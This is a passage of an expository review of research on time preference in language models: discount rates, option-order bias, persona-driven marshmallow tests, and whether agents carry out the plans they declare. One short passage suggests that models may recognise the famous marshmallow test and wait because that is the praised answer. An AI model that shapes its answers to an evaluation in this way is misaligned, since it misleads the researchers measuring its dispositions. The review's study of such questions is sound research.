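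Because the models in *EconEvals* choose for someone else, their rates also suggest how they might advise people on saving. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have a user wait a year only for about $110 or more, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for about $106. A user whose savings earn 4 per cent would do better with the second model, since the first turns down more offers that pay above that rate. A model might choose differently for itself. In gambles, Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 behaved differently when advising a teenager or a pensioner than when playing the part of one.

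### Answers that change although no time has passed

An estimate of present bias presupposes that the model trades money against delay in some orderly way. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, checked this with a simple model of the probability of choosing the later payment,

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d · d + b_p · r),

where d is the number of days between the payments, r is the percentage by which the later one is larger, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. For a respondent who dislikes waiting and likes money, b_d is negative and b_p positive. On a chart with delay along the bottom and premium up the side, the line where the two options are equally likely should therefore slope upwards, because a longer wait needs a larger premium.

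Most of the models did not require more compensation for a longer wait. With thinking switched on, so that the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the premium Qwen3-4B required fell as the wait grew longer. Several other thinking models also lacked the expected pattern. Qwen3-8B showed it most clearly, both with and without thinking, but the premium it required differed between the two modes. The failure is surprising because thinking made models more rational elsewhere in the same study. With thinking on, their choices satisfied the standard axioms of rational choice more often, and Qwen3-4B accepted or refused gambles almost exactly according to their expected value.

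One might also expect a model with an orderly time preference to shift it when told to. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models. Each model saw eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and was asked for the number of the first question where it would choose to wait. In some runs the prompt told the model to be future-oriented, and in others present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini shifted strongly in the instructed direction. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, and the smaller Llama 3.1 model's answers were scattered.

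The answer format may explain some of this. To reply with one number, a model has to work through eight choices silently and remember that an early switch means patience. GPT-4o may have understood the instruction but got the numbering backwards. The two successes are also ambiguous, because a model can follow an instruction to be patient whatever it would prefer without one. However, Mazyaki and colleagues found that both models favoured later payments when asked to play a finance minister and earlier ones when asked to play someone living through a disaster, so the models' patience depends at least partly on the role they are given.

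Adding a deadline to a question about patience gives it a correct answer, which most such questions lack. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models 960 prompts each, offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum from $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also stated when the outcome would be judged. If that was in one, two or five years, the $20,000 was the correct choice because the larger sum would not arrive in time.

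Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from Alibaba, made that mistake 47 per cent of the time with a one-year deadline, 50 per cent with two years and 53 per cent with five. Despite these near-even rates, its answers were nearly deterministic, because it usually took whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the order, it kept the same choice in 6 per cent of cases or fewer. The size of the larger payment made almost no difference. The researchers also found that the model's internal activity arranged deadlines in order from seconds to centuries, but its choices did not reliably depend on this information.

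Leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the payment that would arrive by the deadline 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' success to a rule of thumb, which is to take the earlier payment whenever the deadline is under ten years. This is a weak criticism by itself, because the larger payment arrives at ten years and a model that reasoned perfectly would have the same cut-off. The results for deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both payments arrive in time, are stronger evidence. At those deadlines the smaller Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, began to choose according to the order of the options, but Opus 4.7 did not.

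The order of the options mattered even without a deadline. Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment 94 per cent of the time when it was listed second and 17 per cent when it was listed first. The average of 55 per cent would suggest mild patience, which describes neither set of answers. Reversing the order in half the questions, as Fish and colleagues do, stops this bias from pushing the average one way, but the average may still not correspond to any preference. The same bias could spoil a test of plans. If an experimenter listed the larger reward second when asking Sonnet 4.6 for its plan, and first when the choice came due, the change in order would produce many apparent reversals unrelated to time.

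### Extra weight on the first month

The models in *EconEvals* were steadier, and their answers at different delays allow a rough test for present bias. Suppose a model is indifferent between $100 now and a payment of X in T years. If it discounts quasi-hyperbolically, with a long-run rate of ρ a year, then

100 = β · e^(−ρT) · X,

and the annual rate implied by its choice is

ln(X/100)/T = ρ + (−ln β)/T.

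β reduces the value of every delayed reward by the same factor, however long the delay, so it raises the annual discount rate more when the delay is short. A β of 0.98 adds about 24 percentage points to the annual rate for a one-month delay, 2 points for a one-year delay and less than half a point for a five-year delay. With a β of 1, the rate is the same at every delay.

| Implied annual rate | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
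|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview shows the pattern that present bias predicts. A ρ of 9.9 per cent and a β of 0.988 reproduce its first two rates exactly and give 11.2 and 10.2 per cent for the other two, close to the measured values. GPT-5's rates are nearly flat, and o4-mini's lowest rate is for the shortest delay, the reverse of present bias. Across all 16 models, the one-month rate was the highest for nine and tied for highest with the five-year rate for one more.

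A β of 0.988 is close to what Augenblick and colleagues estimated for people choosing between cash payments, and it implies a present bias too weak to produce many reversals. Suppose a model with these parameters must choose between $100 and a larger payment one month later. While both payments are still in the future, it plans to wait for anything above about $100.83. Once the $100 is available immediately, it waits only for more than about $102.09. It would therefore abandon its plan to wait only if the larger payment fell within that gap of about $1.25. In the earlier example of 100 and 120, it would wait.

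Fish and colleagues suggest that the high one-month rate may also reflect the inconvenience of waiting, though they mention hyperbolic discounting as an alternative. In one of its 20 answers, Gemini turned down $105 in a month partly on the grounds that keeping track of a future payment was not worth $5 to most users. A fixed cost of about $1.25 has almost the same effect on a choice about $100 as a β of 0.988. At $10,000, the fixed cost would still be about $1.25, while present bias would raise the amount needed to justify waiting by about $125.

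Same-delay pairs would not settle that question, because a user has to keep track of both payments when neither is immediate, but they would show whether immediacy matters. Tak and colleagues included suitable choices, with payments 14 days apart starting today, in two weeks or in four weeks. But their formula contains only the premium and the gap between the payments, so it cannot detect a difference between the three cases. A 2024 benchmark of cognitive biases in language models also tests for hyperbolic discounting by adding the same delay to both options.

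Such a test can only show a failure of stationarity, because the model answers both questions before it has had a chance to keep or break a plan. Among Halevy's students, such a failure did not reliably predict who would later change their mind.

For a language model, inferring consistency from stationarity is safer in one special case. Suppose the harness gives the model the same prompt on Monday and Wednesday, offering $100 now or $110 in a month, with nothing else in the context. The weights have not changed, so the answers must be the same apart from sampling noise, and time invariance holds. Since any two of Halevy's properties imply the third, a model that fails stationarity here will also be inconsistent. An agent on a long task does not meet these conditions, because by Wednesday its context contains its plan and two days of work, either of which may change the answer. Researchers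 have seen the discount parameter k rise even within a conversation.

### Do stated preferences predict what an agent does?

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes "what LLMs would say is what they would do". Even a single response can give reason to doubt this. On one of the Kirby questions, Qwen3-4B, playing a heroin user, wrote that it would prefer $14 today, explained why, and then answered "later". A researcher would call the model impatient based on its explanation but patient based on its answer.

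The evidence on whether stated preferences carry over to other settings is mixed. Fish and colleagues also measured how models trade off a company's revenue against equal pay for its workers. Model families that favoured equality in that test also produced text that American readers judged further to the left. This suggests that a stylised test can detect a general disposition, although the comparison covers only a handful of developers. Fish and colleagues made no such comparison for patience, and leave open whether the interest rates hold in other contexts.

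In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported that models' stated preferences predicted the advice they gave and the requests they refused, but not their performance on agentic tasks. Advice and refusals, like stated preferences, are short written responses to a prompt. Taking a reward in the middle of a task is more like the agentic work, which stated preferences did not predict. Abels and colleagues also found that standard tests did not reliably predict how models played their multi-step games.

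The method used to elicit a preference can affect how large the gap between a model's stated and actual choices appears. If Qwen3-4B had gone on to take smaller, earlier rewards in a long task, this behaviour would have seemed much less patient than its standard Kirby score implied, but roughly consistent with its switching points. A researcher who wants to compare a model's stated and actual choices therefore needs to ask about the same rewards and delays that the agent will later face, in the same format.

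## Do agents keep waiting for a larger reward once they have started?

Two studies from 2026 gave language-model agents a version of the marshmallow test. Most agents waited to the end, and nearly all did when the prompt gave them no character to play. The test measures whether a child keeps waiting, which psychologists who study children treat as a different task from choosing to wait. *Waiting for the better reward*, a comparison of young children in two cultures, calls the two tasks delay maintenance and delay choice. Delay maintenance requires the child to keep resisting a treat within reach, while in delay choice the child picks an option once, as a model does when it answers a single question about money.

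In both studies, an agent earns a reward of 1 if it eats the marshmallow at any step and 2 if it lasts through 20 simulated minutes. Eating ends the run, while waiting takes the agent to the next minute and the same choice. The researchers varied the agent's age (child, adult, senior or unstated) and how much it wanted the marshmallow (crave, like, neutral or unstated). They also varied whether it could see other agents' choices and whether questioning itself before answering was required or optional. Manakina and colleagues ran all 64 combinations on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, by the same three researchers, covers eight models.

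| | One model | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 19,200 | 84,540 |
| Ate at the first decision | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| Ate at any step | 24.1% | 17.6% |
| Waited to the end | 75.9% | 82.4% |

Of the 84,540 agents, 14,025 ate, which is 16.6 per cent, so the reported 17.6 per cent is probably an average over the experimental conditions. The larger study seems to include the smaller one's runs, because both report 15 invalid runs and about 4,600 failures for Gemini. If the runs do overlap, the other seven models gave in about 14 per cent of the time, and the two studies are not independent evidence.

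### Survival curves and hazards

A survival curve shows the share of agents still waiting after each step. It depends on the hazard, which is the probability that an agent eats at a given step if it has not eaten before. If the hazards at successive steps are h₁, h₂ and so on, the share still waiting after step t is

S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_t).

Among the eight models, 6.2 per cent of agents ate at the first decision, leaving 93.8 per cent still waiting. If the hazard at the second decision were 1 per cent, meaning that 1 per cent of those still waiting ate, 92.9 per cent of the original group would remain. Both papers calculate this proportion with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which multiplies together the proportions that keep waiting at each decision and can also handle subjects who drop out before their outcome is known. Almost every run here continues until the agent eats or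 time runs out, so the curve is simply the proportion still waiting.

To estimate how each condition changes the hazard, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, with one row of data for every step that an agent reached:

log(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + b · X.

The term α_t is the baseline for each step, X represents the agent's conditions, and e^b is the odds ratio for a condition. For Gemini, the odds ratio for a child compared with an adult was 66.3, so if an adult had a 0.5 per cent chance of eating at some step, a child in otherwise identical conditions would have a 25 per cent chance. If those chances held at every step, about 90 per cent of the adults would wait through all 20 steps, and almost none of the children would.

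The regression multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step. It would still give a single odds ratio for the whole run if most agents playing children ate at once and the few who didn't then waited as reliably as agents playing adults. The odds ratios are therefore best read alongside the curves.

### What the completion rates leave out

An agent that always prefers the two marshmallows might still answer "eat" once in a hundred steps because of random sampling. Its chance of getting through 20 steps would then be 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. The eight models together waited to the end 82.4 per cent of the time, so that figure alone can't show whether an agent is impatient or is patient but occasionally answers "eat" by chance.

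Random errors in the marshmallow task also always look like impatience, because an agent that means to wait but eats by mistake cannot undo it, whereas one that means to eat but waits by mistake can eat a minute later. In the planning test described earlier, errors would produce switches both towards and away from the smaller reward, and an experimenter could compare the two.

The first decision rules out a constant error rate. A constant rate that left 82.4 per cent of agents waiting would have made about 1 per cent eat at the first decision, but 6.2 per cent did. After that, an average error rate of about 0.7 per cent per step among the agents still waiting is enough to account for all the remaining failures.

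This spike could occur even if no agent's inclination changed. Suppose 9 per cent of agents have a 65 per cent chance of eating at every step, and the other 91 per cent have a 0.5 per cent chance. About 6.3 per cent of the whole group would then eat at the first decision and 82.3 per cent would last to the end, very close to the real figures. Each agent's hazard stays constant, but the group's hazard falls steeply over the first few steps because the impatient agents leave.

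The average waiting times confirm that the failures came early. Agents in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* waited 16.47 steps on average. If each agent that finished counts for 19 steps, the finishers account for 15.66 steps of that average, and the agents that gave in lasted between four and five steps on average. If they had had a constant 1 per cent chance of giving in at each step, they would have lasted about nine. The same calculation for Gemini gives fewer than two steps.

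Both papers report median times that cannot describe a typical agent. Manakina and colleagues give a median time-to-eat of about 14.8 steps. But over three-quarters of their agents never ate, so the whole group has no median, and over half of those that ate did so at the first decision. The later paper gives a median of about 17 steps among the agents that failed. If half of them had lasted that long, the average wait for all agents would have been above 17 steps instead of 16.47. The most likely explanation is that both figures are averages of medians from separate conditions, and that conditions in which most agents finished were counted as about 19 steps. For example, 50 conditions at 19 and 14 at zero would average 14.8.

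The eight models differed far more than one would expect from the overall rates. The table covers the 98 per cent of early endings for which the researchers could classify the agent's stated reason.

| Model | Classified failures | When it tended to give in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | Rarely at any step |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 267 | Rarely at any step |
| Qwen3-235B | 934 | First two or three minutes |
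| Devstral Small | 1,183 | At the start and again after minute 14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,363 | Early |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,123 | At the start and again after minute 14 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 3,350 | Early |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4,545 | Early |

These are counts, not rates, and Gemini probably had about twice as many runs as the others. Even so, Gemini and DeepSeek produced 57 per cent of the failures, while GPT-4o-mini hardly ever failed. The paper also groups the models inconsistently, listing Qwen in one place among those with a nearly flat hazard and in another among those with an early spike.

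### Why a stable discounter would not give in late

Under discounting, taking one marshmallow now is always worth 1, and the value of waiting for two depends on how many steps remain. The table uses the three discount functions introduced earlier.

| Steps left | Exponential, δ = 0.95 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| 13 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 1.23 |
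| 5 | 1.55 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.82 | 1.39 |

The value of waiting rises in every column as the end approaches. Waiting is worth less than 1 to the agents in the first two columns at the first decision, so they eat then and never reach the point at which waiting would be the better choice. The third agent waits at the first decision and has a slightly stronger reason to wait at each later one. A stable discounter therefore either eats at the first decision or waits at every decision.

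The classic preference reversal requires a smaller reward that is distant when the agent plans and immediate when it chooses. The marshmallow is immediate from the first step, so there is no later moment when present bias would begin to favor it. Foreseeing one's own weakness doesn't cause a reversal either. The sophisticated film-goer settled for the acceptable film because a later self would have given in, but in this task the later selves have the most reason to keep waiting.

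Present bias could still contribute to the spike at the first decision. An agent with a δ of 0.99, asked well in advance, would value the two marshmallows at 1.64 times the one and plan to wait. Once the test began, it would eat immediately if its β were below about 0.61. An agent with a β of 1 and a δ of 0.95 would also eat immediately, but it would have said so beforehand. Neither study asked agents for a plan before the marshmallow was available, so the results cannot distinguish present bias from steeper discounting. An experimenter could do so by describing the test ten steps before it starts and asking the agent what it will do.

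About two-thirds of the failures among the eight models, and nearly half of Gemini's, came after the first decision. Some came late in the wait. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* reproduces part of a run in which GPT-4o-mini, playing an adult who was alone and felt neutral about marshmallows, ate at minute 17 of 20. To prefer one marshmallow at that point over two marshmallows three minutes later, an agent would need a δ below 0.79. With that δ, the two marshmallows would have been worth only 0.02 of a marshmallow at the start, so the agent would have eaten immediately instead of waiting 17 minutes.

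People sometimes have good reasons to stop waiting partway. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* (Fung, Bode and Murawski, 2017), which also used survival analysis, the 50 participants faced random delays and could give up on one reward to pursue others. Children may doubt that the second marshmallow will come. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, three- and four-year-olds waited an average of 734 seconds out of a possible 900, but only 535 or 394 seconds after adults had broken commitments to them. Neither reason applied to the agents, because the prompt gave the rules and how many of the 20 minutes had passed, and they had nothing else to do with the time.

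That leaves noise, drift and role-play as explanations for the late failures. Noise fits a low, steady hazard such as GPT-4o-mini's. It fits Llama and Devstral less well, because their hazard rose again after minute 14 and a constant error rate would have kept it flat. By then the agent's prompt contained a long history of its own answers, which might have influenced the next one.

The agents' explanations also changed over the run. Craving or impulse was the main reason given in 43 per cent of failures in the first minutes and 16 per cent of those in the last. Fatigue rose to 20 per cent, and most of the rare cases in which an agent had misunderstood the rules came late. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished the wait may eat without being impatient. The researchers doubt that the models were tired. They think it is more likely that the models had learned how people write about self-control,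 and they point out that a prompt full of elapsed minutes makes fatigue a natural thing to mention. In any case, a written reason is weak evidence about what caused the action.

### Whose impatience is it?

The strongest influence on waiting was the character that the researchers assigned.

| Comparison | Odds ratio, Gemini | Odds ratio, eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Child, compared with adult | 66.3 | 8.65 |
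| Senior, compared with adult | 7.55 | 5.60 |
| Likes, compared with craves | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Neutral, compared with craves | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| No appetite stated, compared with craves | 0.19 | 0.24 |

By comparison, requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds modestly, by 42 per cent for Gemini and 10 per cent across the eight models. Agents given no age had similar odds to those described as adults, with an odds ratio of 0.90 in the larger study. Failures were concentrated among agents playing children, seniors and people with cravings.

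When the researchers removed both age and appetite from the prompt, completion approached 100 per cent, both for Gemini alone and for all eight models pooled. The spike at the first decision also shrank. So the models waited by default in this task, and the overall failure rates depend heavily on which personas the researchers included. Only one of the 16 combinations of age and appetite leaves both unstated. If the researchers had included three kinds of child and one adult, the same models would have looked much less patient.

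A few personas could produce the whole spike at the first decision, even if the other agents had no early impulse to eat. One of the 16 combinations is a child who craves the treat, and it accounts for 6.25 per cent of a balanced set of runs. If every such agent ate at the first decision and no other agent did, the rate would be almost exactly the 6.2 per cent observed across the eight models. Two such combinations would produce Gemini's 12.5 per cent. The real pattern was surely less tidy than these examples.

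The reasons agents gave for their failures matched the roles they were playing. Agents playing children cited craving or impulse in 54 per cent of their failures and a weighing of costs and benefits in 12 per cent. For agents playing seniors, the figures were 19 and 64 per cent. An agent told to play a child who craves sweets may be following its instructions well when it eats the marshmallow. Calling that a failure of self-control assumes that the reward mattered more to the agent than staying in character, which neither study establishes.

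The near-perfect waiting without personas isn't strong evidence of patience either. By waiting, the agent gets two rewards instead of one and gives up nothing it could use elsewhere. The marshmallow test is also famous, so a model may recognise it and wait because waiting is the answer people praise. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models' reasoning often refers to well-known results when a task resembles a published economic experiment.

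### Do agents give in because others do?

The two studies disagree about how seeing other agents' choices affects waiting. Agents could see one another's choices in half the runs and were alone in the other half. Manakina and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.78 for isolated agents (95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.83) and conclude that seeing others raises the temptation. But 76.3 per cent of isolated agents finished, compared with 75.4 per cent of those who could see others' choices, a difference of only 0.9 percentage points.

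Both figures can be right, because the personas make most agents either very likely or very unlikely to eat, so even a real effect on the odds barely changes how many finish. An odds ratio of 0.78 would lower a 50 per cent chance of eating to 44 per cent, but a 95 per cent chance only to 94 per cent, and a 0.1 per cent chance to 0.08 per cent.

Across eight models the effect disappeared. The odds ratio was 0.99, indistinguishable from 1, and agents finished slightly more often in company (82.7 per cent) than alone (82.2 per cent). If Gemini's runs are part of that total, the other seven models probably waited slightly more often in company. Company did change how agents explained their failures, since they cited their peers in 5 per cent of failures when they could see them and never when they were alone.

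Copying cannot explain the spike at the first decision, because no agent has acted yet. It could affect later decisions, but all the agents in a run share the same persona, so a craving child who eats after seeing another craving child eat might have eaten anyway. To measure copying, an experimenter would have to script the peers' choices and assign them at random, which Manakina and colleagues suggest for future work.

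### Models that imitate impatient people

Other researchers have deliberately prompted models to act impatiently, as a cheap substitute for human subjects. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 that it was Janice, a child of a given age, and offered it one candy now or two later. They collected ten answers for each version of the prompt.

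| Janice's age | Chose to wait 15 minutes | Chose to wait 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The pattern roughly follows what psychologists have found about children, who become much better at waiting at around three or four. To check that GPT-4 was not just repeating the famous result, the researchers changed the story. In GPT-4's responses, five-year-old Janice sensibly took one candy now over two bitter melons in two hours. She also sensibly refused to wait two years for a second candy, but agreed to wait two months. In another version, she disliked bitter food but still waited two hours for a second bitter melon, hoping to trade both for something sweet.

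Coletta and colleagues' "marshmallow experiment" is a delay-choice task. GPT-4 completes one sentence about what Janice decides and never has to wait. Its answers show what it predicts a child of that age would choose, and a model could predict a two-year-old's choice perfectly without being impatient itself.

Coletta and colleagues also ran an experiment on procrastination. A student has four days to write a report, and writing it means missing that day's film. The films improve each day, so the sensible choice is to write on day 1. The researchers set the losses from missing the four films at 1, 2, 4 and 7. With a β of 0.4 and no other discounting, a naive student postpones every day and misses the best film, much as the naif with the library fine paid the most. A sophisticated student postpones only once, because on day 2 they foresee that any further delay would last until day 4, and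 a loss of 2 now is smaller than the discounted loss of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8.

GPT-4 played students with different grade averages and named the day on which each would write a report. It chose later days for students with lower grades. With the deadline extended to ten days, it was still less likely to choose the last day for students with higher grades, but no longer more likely to choose the first.

Coletta and colleagues present these answers as time-inconsistent behaviour, but a single answer cannot show that. Procrastination in the economic sense means planning to write tomorrow and then putting it off again the next day. GPT-4 named one day and was never asked again. A time-consistent student who discounted each day by more than half would also prefer to write later, and would do so on the planned day. To test for time inconsistency, the experiment would have to ask for a plan on day 1 and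 a decision on each day after it.

*Simulación del Descuento Hiperbólico mediante Grandes Modelos de Lenguaje (LLMs)* (Peñaloza Guamán, 2026), an economics thesis from the University of Cuenca in Ecuador, shows that a prompt can directly set a model's measured present bias. Peñaloza Guamán gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite three characters and 15 choices between money now and more money in one to 24 months. The estimated β was 0.997 for an accountant with savings and no debts, 0.687 for an ordinary person who answers by intuition, and 0.325 for a 26-year-old with irregular income, two debts and no savings.

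The thesis acknowledges that the prompt induced the third character's extreme impatience. Some of that impatience is not a bias, because one of the character's debts is a credit card charging 95 per cent a year, and using $80 to pay it down saves over $6 in interest in the first month. Someone in that position should take $80 now rather than $85 in a month. Estimates of β also ranged from 0.05 to 0.70 among 181 simulated agents with this profile, which shows how much sampling alone can change a value calculated from 15 answers. Adding a short passage about future regret raised this character's average β by about 0.31, so the prompt could evidently change the estimate in either direction.

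It is unclear how far these findings apply to current models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and most of the eight models in the larger marshmallow study were small or already old when tested. None is among the leading models in late 2026. Cook and colleagues found that personas had weaker and less reliable effects in newer models, although they tested mainly small open ones and much of their evidence comes from games about sharing money. They also used a sequential task in which the model receives job offers one at a time and must accept each or keep searching. A patient searcher turns down a mediocre offer in the hope of a better one. The discount factors implied by these decisions were harder to reconcile with any stable preference than the models' choices in one-shot games, and Peñaloza Guamán puts their range at roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Unlike the larger reward in the marshmallow test, a better job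 offer may never come, so accepting early can reflect caution about risk as well as impatience.

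## Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

The agents in the marshmallow studies never stated a plan, so those studies can't show whether agents follow their plans. Other researchers have asked agents to declare a plan and then compared it with what the agents did. This measures the gap between plan and execution directly, but the tasks offer no smaller reward along the way, so an agent that departs from its plan is not necessarily being impatient.

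The most detailed of these studies, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on tasks from four benchmarks. ALFWorld supplied 134 household chores in a text-based simulation. Mind2Web supplied 1,341 tasks on websites, WebArena supplied another 204, and SWE-bench Verified supplied 500 real software bugs to fix.

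Each model first declared which of four kinds of plan it would use. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps. A sequential plan is also a list, but the agent may revise the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals, each with its own steps. A search plan sets out several alternative approaches, and the agent picks one. After the model wrote its plan, the harness passed it to a ReAct agent running the same model. ReAct is a generic version of the agent loop described earlier. The plan was in the agent's context, but the program did not force the agent to follow it.

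### How a program decides whether the agent kept its plan

A rule-based program compared each plan with the actions that followed. It discarded any text that named no action, then matched each remaining step to an action of the same kind on the same object, using different rules for each benchmark. It counted a plan as kept only if every step had a match and the matches came in the declared order, but it allowed other actions in between.

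In one ALFWorld run, the agent planned to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It visited two countertops before it took a mug, then did everything else as declared, so this plan counts as kept. If the agent had skipped only the cleaning, the plan would have counted as broken.

Two people also judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs. They agreed on 71, and would have agreed on about 55 by chance. After correcting for chance, the program agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other, so it is roughly as good as a human judge. But the question is hard even for people, so small differences between the rates below mean little.

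| Plans kept in order | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

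Each cell gives the lowest and highest of the three models' rates, and some of the cells for the shortest and longest plans are based on few runs. In their abstract, Oota and colleagues give a range of 22 to 45 per cent for three of the benchmarks, excluding WebArena. Their results include one lower rate, 12.1 per cent for Gemma on SWE-bench Verified, so the range should start at 12.

The paper treats WebArena as a special case because plans there were short. The text gives an average of 3.3 to 3.8 steps and rates of 66 to 69 per cent, but the table gives averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps, no shorter than on Mind2Web, and rates of 42 to 68 per cent. Even among plans of six or seven steps, agents kept to the planned order far more often on WebArena than on the other benchmarks, so something other than length must explain the difference. The matching rules may be more lenient for WebArena, or its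 tasks may leave less room to do things in another order.

Longer plans give an agent more chances to miss a step, so the share it keeps will inevitably fall somewhat with length. On ALFWorld, the share fell more steeply than this alone would explain. Gemma kept half of its plans of four or five steps. With the same chance of keeping each step, it would have kept about 36 per cent of its plans of six or seven steps, but it kept 5 per cent. Part of the reason is that its longer plans tended to be hierarchical rather than sequential. It kept 49 per cent of its sequential plans, which averaged 4.3 steps, and 1 per cent of its hierarchical plans, which averaged 10. Each run was also limited to 24 actions, which may have cut off some of the longest plans.

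### Departures that do no harm

A broken plan in this study may reflect an error, such as forgetting to clean the mug, a sensible revision in response to a new finding, or a harmless reordering. If the office agent planned to check the workstation's warranty and then its dimensions, but checked them in the opposite order, the program would count the plan as broken.

The check is especially strict for sequential plans. The researchers' definition lets an agent with a sequential plan change its remaining steps, but the program counts such a change as a departure. Most of the plans that DeepSeek and Qwen declared on ALFWorld were sequential. Predefined plans are better evidence because they rule out changes. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek and Qwen kept 30 and 28 per cent of their predefined plans, only slightly more than the 23 and 21 per cent for sequential plans. Permitted revisions therefore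 explain at most some of the gap between declared and executed plans.

Many departures from a plan did not prevent success. With a plan in its context, Qwen completed 54 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks but followed only 24 per cent of its plans in order, so it must have departed from its plan and still succeeded in at least about 30 per cent of runs.

### What happens when the program enforces the plan

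Oota and colleagues also built a separate program for each kind of plan, so that the declared structure controlled what the agent did next. The program for predefined plans works through the steps in order. The hierarchical program assigns subgoals one at a time to copies of the model. The search program tries up to four alternative plans, starting over for each, and a model then picks the most promising attempt.

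Enforcement raised DeepSeek's success on ALFWorld from 48 per cent of tasks to 72 per cent when the program followed the model's own declaration, and to 92 per cent when the search program ran on every task, whatever kind of plan the model had declared. The headline result is the 92 per cent figure.

| DeepSeek's success rate | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44% | 38% | 46% |
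| Plan in context, not enforced | 48% | 36% | 47% |
| Declared kind of plan enforced | 72% | 42% | 46% |
| Predefined plan enforced on every task | 56% | 37% | 37% |
| Sequential plan enforced on every task | 63% | 40% | 39% |
| Hierarchical plan enforced on every task | 84% | 44% | 54% |
| Search enforced on every task | 92% | 40% | 58% |

The search program also gets several attempts at each task, about 3.3 on average in ALFWorld. To test how much this mattered, the researchers ran the plain loop without a plan three times and let the same judge choose among the attempts. Success rose only from 44 to 53 per cent. It would have reached only 60 per cent even if a task had counted as solved whenever any of the three attempts succeeded. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than extra attempts.

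Enforcing a plan resembles a commitment device, since it removes the agent's option of doing something else later. With predefined plans, the strictest form of commitment, DeepSeek gained 8 points on ALFWorld but lost 10 on WebArena, which suggests that straying from good plans is not the main reason agents fail. The larger gains came from hierarchical and search plans, but their programs also make the model break the task up or compare several attempts, usually with more computation. Gemma is an exception, since its success on ALFWorld rose from 15 to 52 per cent with predefined plans alone. A weaker agent may therefore gain more from being unable to improvise.

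DeepSeek often succeeded without finishing its plan. When hierarchical plans were enforced, it completed every planned step in only 37 per cent of its ALFWorld runs but succeeded in 84 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, it completed the whole plan in one run in 200 but repaired 44 per cent of the faults.

Even where enforcement helps, it is not evidence of impatience, because it would help a careless agent as well as an impulsive one. In the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants could choose whether to bind themselves, and those who did had earlier been more prone to put work off. Here the agents had no such choice because the researchers imposed the commitment.

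The agents were also poor at choosing what to commit to. Oota and colleagues randomly shuffled each model's declarations among the tasks and calculated how often the enforced plans would then have succeeded. The success rate was about the same as with the real declarations, so the models were not matching the kind of plan to the task.

### Good plans, poorly carried out

Some agents often fail to carry out even good plans. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave agents human plans for 104 tasks on live websites. Experts had marked the essential stages of each task, and a model turned these into short lists of subgoals, which the researchers corrected by hand. The main agent, which used OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano model, completed every subgoal in 38.5 per cent of the plans and achieved the user's aim in 36.4 per cent of the tasks. Agents using Claude Haiku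 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved the user's aim in 29.2 and 17.3 per cent of the tasks, respectively.

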